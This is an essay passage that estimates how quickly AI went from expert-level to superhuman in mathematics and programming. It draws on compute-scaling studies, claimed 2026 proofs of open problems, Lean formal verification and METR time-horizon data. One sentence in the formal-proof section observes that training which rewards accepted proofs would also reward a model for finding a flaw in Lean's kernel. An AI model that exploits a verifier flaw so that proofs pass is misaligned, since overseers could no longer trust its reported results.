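No public study appears to measure the exchange rate between pre-training and reinforcement learning for a frontier model of 2026. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits scaling laws to small experiments and tests whether they predict larger ones, but describes the basic relationships as still poorly understood. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tests one method on language models of several sizes and finds that larger models generally gain more from it, while the smallest got slightly worse on AMC,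 a mathematics contest. If larger models also gain more at the frontier, pre-training and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects, and a single exchange rate between them is misleading.

A reply to Ord's argument is that developers can use longer reasoning to produce training data. A developer can give a model 100 times the usual inference compute on hard problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to find them with less reasoning. That model can then use long reasoning to solve harder problems, and the developer can repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Search found better moves than the network alone, and training taught the network to choose those moves without search.

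This would let the developer pay the cost once, instead of users paying it for every answer. It works best where a program can check the answers, so Ord's estimate probably errs further toward pessimism for mathematics and coding than for other fields. But the reply doesn't show how much improvement each round brings, or how many rounds it would take to pass the best human.

### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

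*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that scores on MATH Level 5 rise by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same increase raises scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 12 points. The trend in mathematics is noisy, and the data exclude o1 and many other top models because their compute is unknown. Newer models also beat older ones that used the same amount of compute, so part of the apparent effect could come from better methods.

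Tenfold increases in compute can't keep adding the same number of points to a score, because scores can't exceed 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and control for release date and developer. They find that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, which raises a score of 50% to 69% but a score of 90% only to 95%.

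Time horizons avoid the problem of a maximum score. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's task lengths with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. A straight-line fit on logarithmic scales has a slope of 0.694, so a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with tasks about five times as long (10^0.694).

The title includes "kind of" because better methods arrived along with the extra compute, and their effects can't be separated in the data. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. Release date predicted task length better than compute did. Data were missing for o1, o3 and other recent models. A fit to four GPT models alone gave a factor of 3.2.

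The LLaMA families allow a rough check because training methods stayed the same within each family. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is capability on their combined scale. Tenfold compute raises C by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, which makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long. The separate values for the three families give factors of 2.8 to 5.5. This suggests that a fivefold increase is roughly right, or a little high, for compute alone. But this check relies on two fitted relationships, and the LLaMA models had little of the reinforcement learning that now takes up so much compute.

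### How well training compute predicts the interval

At fivefold growth a year, compute alone adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to C each year. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, so compute accounts for about half of their progress. Compute alone would double time horizons about every eight months, while the full rate of progress doubles them every four to five months.

In other estimates, compute accounts for more of the progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, and that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 22,000 over the same period. Training compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and about three-quarters on MATH Level 5.

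The highest of these shares is the least convincing for current models. The best model in Mertens and colleagues' later data is GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. They also calculate that training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from the best early model, Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the increase was at most about 600-fold, and other factors must explain more of the improvement.

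A forecast from compute alone makes the interval twice as long as it should be if compute supplies half of all progress, and about 18% too long if compute supplies 85%. An interval forecast at 4.1 years from compute alone would therefore last roughly 2 to 3.5 years, provided the range is 8.2 doublings wide and both trends continue.

The claim that compute drives progress is thus only partly true. Compute is probably the largest single input over the long run, but total training compute may not reflect rapid improvement when developers change how they use it, as they did after GPT-4. For forecasts a few years ahead, the past rate of capability growth is a better guide because it includes the effects of every cause. Such forecasts still require knowing where the median expert and the best human fall on the capability scale, and Ho, Denain and colleagues placed only models and benchmarks on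 theirs.

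## Mathematics: what has happened and what it shows

Nobody has placed the median mathematician and the best one on a capability scale, so any estimate of how long AI takes to go from expert-level to superhuman in mathematics has to be based on a record of what AI has solved and when. The same record can be used to test the premise that AI's performance in mathematics responds to compute as its performance in games did.

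### School problems, contests and benchmarks

Mint reports that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of simple word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Two years later OpenAI's best model passed that test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT. On a test of competition problems, it solved 23% of the hardest questions in mid-2023. By the end of 2024 OpenAI's score on the test was 95%.

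AI went from silver-medal to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one year. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and that the systems then needed several days, while contestants had four and a half hours. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Three former medallists graded an OpenAI model's work and gave it the same score. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, several models scored all 42 points in 2026, though the Olympiad's coordinators didn't certify those results.

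The models improved more than a gain of seven points a year suggests, because they also stopped needing translators and extra days. The contest can't measure any further improvement.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between the two scores, Epoch AI revised the problems after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. If errors were equally common in Tier 4 and always lost the model the point, the early score should have been about 9%, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

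These tests don't show when AI matched the median mathematician, because their problems have known answers and professional mathematicians work mostly on unsolved questions.

### Open problems in 2026

By the end of 2025, AI had solved few problems that mathematicians cared about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that the models were "doing things that humans know how to do already", and that mathematics had not had its Deep Blue moment. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models could solve problems about as hard as those in contests. Alberto (2026), who quotes Litt in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks this judgement was out of date by May.

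The table lists the main results that AI companies and their users announced in 2026. Mathematicians have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Date | Problem | Age | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 80 years | Internal OpenAI model |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture | 50 years | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | 87 years | Claude Fable 5 |
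| 1 August | Ten results in several fields | Various | Early version of Astra |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Prize problem since 2000 | Internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October | At least 372 problems | Often decades | The same OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Internal Claude model, with a mathematician |
| 23–24 November | VP ≠ VNP | 47 years | Claude and an OpenAI system, separately |

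The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+δ) for every δ > 0 once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceeds this limit for some fixed δ. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, verified the construction and wrote it up. People could also use the model's technique on other problems. A week after OpenAI published the construction, other researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

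The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point. In this example it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), reverses the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a non-zero constant determinant has another polynomial map that reverses it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. Checking a counterexample takes only algebra, but people had tried and failed to find one since 1939. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought it highly unlikely that the model had found the counterexample by brute force.

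OpenAI's ten results of August included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory, and new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000 in tokens. That figure excludes failed attempts, and Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*) reports that two older models also proved the existence of non-sofic groups once people knew to ask. Some of the sudden progress in July and August therefore came from people asking the right questions of models that could already answer them.

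The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a smooth flow developing infinite speeds. OpenAI claimed in September that its model had found such a breakdown after 88 hours of work. The claim depended partly on earlier human research. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted his progress with Alpöge hours before OpenAI's claim, and their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

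A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they contain solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems from across mathematics. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. One manuscript claims to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had thought about the conjecture for more than a decade, told Mint that a colleague assumed she was joking when she suggested in August that AI might solve it.

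### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematicians can't read hundreds of long papers quickly, so they increasingly depend on formal proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that after four years, twelve referees were only "99% sure" the proof was right. Hales began a formal proof in 2003 and finished it in 2014.

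*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular system for such proofs, has two main parts. A large program expands the author's code, including its shortcuts, into a very simple language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Errors in the large program do no harm as long as the kernel catches them.

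A proof that passes the kernel can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog that Buzzard runs, sets out four questions to ask about any such claim:

1. Does the formal statement express the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

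The first question is the hardest to automate. In Lean, for example, 2 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A statement meant to use ordinary subtraction might then be true only because of this rule, and the kernel would accept its proof. The fourth question also matters in practice. Lean's developers had to repair a fault in the kernel in 2026, and training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a model for finding another.

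About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, but Xena noted in November that nobody had yet applied the tests to them systematically. According to another passage from the same post, quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026), of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

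A formal proof also doesn't show which idea made the argument work, whether the theorem matters, or how much the author owes to earlier research.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-verified and most famous result of the year is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis states that all of them except those at the negative even integers have real part 1/2. Alpöge found the proof with an internal version of Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

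The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after going through all four questions. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis from an earlier project (described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*), so Claude couldn't choose an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the library's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided set theory is consistent.

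Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and he put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". The result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, though unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) specifies that this version applies to Dirichlet L-functions, not to every function with a similar conjecture.

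Claude's share of the proof is less certain. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* summarises Alpöge's account. He began in earnest on 6 October by applying existing methods, and tried an approach through the distribution of primes on 20 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November from a combination of several known techniques. Alpöge chose the directions, but Claude supplied important ideas for the combination, some of them from areas he hadn't mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One strong mathematician working with an AI achieved what no mathematician had managed alone, but we don't know whether the AI could have done it without him.

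The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that understanding the proof will be arduous for humans. The institute still calls the Navier–Stokes results "claims". Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that a human claimed a rival proof on the same day as Alpöge's, but the institute's statement refers only to Alpöge's.

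Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report, says mathematicians received OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim with more scepticism partly because the company had allegedly relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged. OpenAI did express its result in Lean, and Hales lists a Navier–Stokes breakdown under an outside force among formalised theorems. If the formal statement is the right one, the result can be correct even though people deserve much of the credit for it.

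### VP versus VNP and matrix multiplication

In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the problem with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, both have more than six billion terms. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant with little work, but nobody has found one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size.

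Claude's paper has 70 pages, and *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 73,000 lines of Lean code accompany it. Anthropic said that no human mathematician had checked the proof. OpenAI's paper also has a formal proof. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two arguments share some ideas but differ at important steps. Having two partly different proofs makes an error less likely, but both formal statements still need the kind of scrutiny that the Riemann proof received. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, according to *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* (РБК-Україна), while Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that P versus NP itself will need new methods.

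The evidence for a claim about matrix multiplication is much weaker. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, from the satirical newsletter therandomarchivist, credits OpenAI with determining exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. This would be a major result, but it needs a better source before it can count toward an estimate of the interval.

### Solved problems and missing failures

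OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems before the October release, so the 372 reported solutions are a success rate of about 9.3%. According to Hindustan Times, 127 of the solutions come with formal proofs. Counting only those lowers the rate to about 3.2%.

Epoch AI's test of Astra on Erdős problems gave a similar figure. On a fixed budget, Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, or 2.9%. If its true success rate had been 9.3%, it would have solved two or fewer only about 4% of the time. But the October release used a different model, different problems and different budgets, so the two tests don't contradict each other. The Erdős test has the advantage that its failures are public.

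A low success rate can still be superhuman. Suppose the 4,000 problems were spread evenly over 50 fields, with 80 in each. The model would then have solved seven or eight in each field within weeks, or two or three if only the formal proofs count. Settling two long-standing problems in a year would be exceptional for a specialist, and most mathematicians never settle one.

The even spread is an assumption, however, and OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to test it. Nobody outside the company knows which 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve. The mathematician Trefor Bazett, cited by The Decoder, says graph theory suits AI unusually well and other fields are harder for it. If most of the solutions came from a third of the fields, the model might be superhuman in those and useless to specialists elsewhere. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the problems and how many of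 them experts had seriously tried to solve.

The record also doesn't show how many of the proofs are false. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 papers, which would be a very low error rate for any group of mathematicians, but probably few people have read most of the others closely.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters repeatedly expected progress in mathematics to take longer than it did. In August 2021, the best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, was 6.9%. The forecasters Steinhardt discussed expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022.

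| Event | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| About half of MATH solved | 2025 (forecast of 2021) | 2022 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2028 (Metaculus median, 2023) | 2025 |
| AI tries thousands of conjectures at once | "The next few years" (Tao, 2025) | October 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2027 (Alberto, August 2026) | November 2026 |

The first gain took less than a year instead of the expected four, and the gold medal took two years instead of five. Four examples are far too few to show that everything arrives in a third of the expected time, and they are skewed because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Tao's 2023 prediction that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026 was about right.

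Even so, the forecasts erred by predicting progress too late, even when the forecasters knew about earlier errors of this kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Mint that things happen faster than you expect "even when you update on the last thing happening faster than you expected". A forecaster should therefore give more weight to early dates than recent experience seems to justify.

Contest scores were a poor guide to when research results would come. Six months after the gold medal, Litt still saw little more than contest-level ability, and four months after that, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Buzzard was also right about the models of 2025, but his description gave little indication of what the 2026 models could do.

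### Why mathematics suits AI

Three features of mathematics help explain the speed. The first is that a program can check a proof, which makes mathematics as suitable for reinforcement learning as games were.

Existing theorems can also be a source of practice problems. The Indian Express describes a common kind of research in which a mathematician takes a known theorem and asks which of its assumptions are necessary. A program could generate such questions from every theorem in a library by dropping an assumption or reversing a statement. Nobody would need to know the answers in advance, because Lean can confirm a disproof as easily as a proof. But many would be trivial or hopeless, and so useless for training.

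Mathematics doesn't require physical experiments. A drug researcher has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover to test an idea, whereas a model can write a proof, check it and start again within minutes. More compute therefore directly increases the number of attempts it can make.

Hilton's forecast of superhuman mathematics depended on reliable translation of ordinary mathematics into formal proofs, which seems to have arrived. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, a task people had expected to take years, and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Agents from the company Axiom Math then translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of code (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). In *Lean for the working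 mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor explains how any colleague who subscribes to a leading model can check papers the same way. An accompanying note is by Buzzard, who suspects he would not have believed this in 2024.

### What proofs leave out

People wrote the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, after decades of deciding which questions were worth asking. Noam Brown said in August that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". There is no obvious way to train a model to do either. The value of a new theory becomes clear only over years, from what other people manage to do with it.

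A strong version of this argument holds that the hardest problems can't be solved without new theories, so AI would stall even at proving theorems. The Riemann hypothesis was the standard example. According to Alpöge, the proof came from combining existing methods, which suggests that a wide knowledge of techniques can achieve more than many mathematicians assumed. But nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether it also contains a new theory. If it does, that would weaken the argument further, because AI would have produced the theory.

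Others object to what this kind of progress does to mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter against the way AI companies approach the subject. They warned that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have since signed the letter. One of the medallists, Martin Hairer, also belongs to a group of nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI. He argues that a problem's importance depends on the new avenues it opens.

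The record so far gives the signatories some support. OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 solutions, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for anyone to read. The unit distance result is evidence against their view, since people used its technique within a week.

Gowers worries most that the mathematical literature will keep growing while fewer people spend years learning to understand it. He has twice seen a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but think that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

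Other mathematicians welcome the change. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London finds the models at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". With their help, he completed routine work in a day that would once have taken weeks. Tao expects more proofs than people can easily process, but thinks mathematics could end up stronger if mathematicians decide which results matter and explain them well. Eugenia Cheng, however, doesn't regard the Riemann proof as mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

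Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of mathematics, so proving more theorems won't settle it. It matters for the length of the interval from expert-level to superhuman because AI can be superhuman at proving stated claims while people remain better at choosing questions and building theories.

### The length of the interval

Under the earlier definition, which limits AI's budget to a mathematician's salary, AI probably matched the median mathematician between December 2025 and July 2026, most likely between February and May. Litt's assessment in January is evidence against a much earlier date. Models solved more than half of the First Proof problems early in 2026, but with varying amounts of human help. By July, a public model had reportedly settled a 50-year-old conjecture in an hour.

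AI probably passed the best specialists in many fields between August and November 2026. The October release is the strongest evidence, because it covers many fields and cost little. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in tokens. If only one attempt in eleven succeeds, as the October figures suggest, and failures cost as much as successes, each solution would cost about $2,200. A mathematician's salary would pay for several solutions a year even at ten times that price.

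The Millennium problems are weaker evidence under this definition than they seem. Globes cites estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing trying to solve them, far more than a salary. People also contributed to both results. The results do show what AI can help achieve when money is not a constraint. If Clay accepts both, AI will have helped settle two of the problems in three months, while people working without it settled one in 26 years, as TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* points out.

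AI is superhuman in mathematics as a whole only if it beats the best specialist in most fields. This is unproven because failed attempts haven't been reported. If the solutions are concentrated in a few fields, or many of the unformalised proofs are wrong, AI might not reach that level until late 2027 or later.

These dates give an interval of about five to eight months, from the spring of 2026 to October. The shortest plausible interval is about three months, from July to October 2026. The interval would be two years if it began in December 2025 and ended in late 2027, and it could be longer if AI makes little progress in the fields where it has so far done poorly.

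The central estimate is much shorter than the compute calculation implies. If effective compute doubles 3.6 times a year, it doubles only 2.4 times in eight months and about seven times in two years, whereas most estimates of the range width ran from 8 to 17 doublings. The interval in mathematics has been closer to that in Go, which was about two years or less, than to that in chess, which was about 16 years.

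Post-training compute may explain part of the difference, since for a time it grew much faster than total training compute. Companies can also use far more inference compute on a single problem than they could with earlier models. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much compute they used to train the models behind these results. The premise that mathematics responds as games did therefore holds for how quickly AI learned to prove theorems, but how much compute contributed to that speed remains unmeasured.

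## Coding: what has happened and what it shows

Computers can check a lot of programming work automatically, as they can check proofs, so one would expect AI to improve at coding with more compute, much as it did at games. It has done so in programming contests, where people write short programs to solve precisely stated problems and a judge runs tests on each answer. This pattern has been weaker in software engineering, which mostly means changing large programs that other people wrote, often for users who haven't fully decided what they want.

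### Programming contests

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first program to do about as well as an ordinary contestant in programming competitions. In February 2022 DeepMind reported that AlphaCode placed, on average, within the top 54% of entrants in ten contests on the website Codeforces. This took an enormous amount of inference compute, because AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem. It then discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten.

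Its successor, AlphaCode 2, beat an estimated 85% of entrants in December 2023. OpenAI's o1 beat 89% in September 2024, with a rating of 1673, and three months later o3 had a rating of about 2700. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in compute between o1 and o3, and the rating rose by more than 1,000 points. In chess, a tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 points. Rating points in coding and chess aren't equivalent, and better training methods also contributed to o3's gain. The best human rating at the time was about 4000, so o3 was still far behind.

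Nine months later, OpenAI's models beat the best human team at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students have five hours to solve 12 problems. The models solved all 12 within the time limit, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini solved ten. A lead of one problem in one contest is weak evidence that AI is better than the best humans, especially since only students can compete. OpenAI didn't publish what its answers cost to produce.

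People kept beating AI for slightly longer in contests whose problems have no perfect answer. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, entrants had ten hours to find the best solution they could to an optimisation problem. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and an OpenAI model came second. In December 2025 an agent built by Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder contest of the same kind against about 800 people, though they were weaker competitors overall than the finalists.

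The length of the interval from expert-level to superhuman depends on which contestants count as experts. The table counts from three possible starting points to the ICPC result, and converts the time into compute at 3.6 doublings of effective compute a year:

| Starting point | Date | Time until September 2025 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, middle of the field | February 2022 | 3.6 years | 13 |
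| AlphaCode 2, top 15% | December 2023 | 1.8 years | 6 |
| o1, top 11% | September 2024 | 1 year | 4 |

The later starting points are more realistic because many people on Codeforces are beginners. Using them gives an interval of one to two years, about as long as in Go, and a range width below the 8 to 17 doublings estimated earlier.

### How METR measures time horizons

A contest problem takes a good programmer an hour or two at most, so contests can't show whether AI can do a job that takes days. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which has four steps:

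1. METR assembles software tasks that range from a few seconds of human work to many hours. The first version combined RE-Bench with HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, and 66 new short ones.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

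If p is the chance of success, t the human time and h the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each time the task doubles in length, the logarithm of the odds falls by β. A large β means the model goes from usually succeeding to usually failing over a narrow range of task lengths.

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks because the best models could do most of the old ones. METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend became steeper. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and the new estimates gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

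### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The longest time horizons have grown more than 200-fold since GPT-4. The figures below come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
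| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are much less certain than the others. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks to show where its ability ended. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

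The long tasks are also the least well measured. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had been timed with people when METR changed the set, and the other times are estimates. If a task estimated at 16 hours actually takes people eight, every model that completes it looks more capable than it is.

Equal increases in time horizon may not be equal gains in skill either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

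This makes the recent progress more impressive. In the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled only about every six months, even though most of the increase fell in the easy stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.6, on the harder stretch, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is only five hours, the doubling time was under five months.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well public models do work related to AI research. The tasks were much longer than before, and some required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design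 new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Success half the time and most of the time

A developer who can't easily tell good work from bad needs an AI that succeeds much more than half the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, makes this point about Mythos in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He calls 50% a low bar and notes that models have much more room to improve on METR's tasks if they must succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

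GPT-5's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply that β is about 0.57. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about four minutes at 95% and 30 seconds at 99%. The last two numbers are only rough, because a few faulty tasks can distort a measurement of 99% reliability, but they show why a model with a long horizon can still need constant supervision.

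In Hilton's formula, where a model succeeds with probability m / (m + t), the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. For Mythos the ratio was at least four, since its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If the ratio stays roughly constant, requiring higher reliability delays each milestone by a fixed time. At four months per doubling, requiring 80% instead of 50% adds eight to ten months.

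### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI in software engineering. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and for each one a model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

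That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A model that scores 90% might be better at software engineering than one that scores 80%, or it might have memorized more of the answers.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. SWE-bench results show that models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they don't establish whether models have passed the median engineer.

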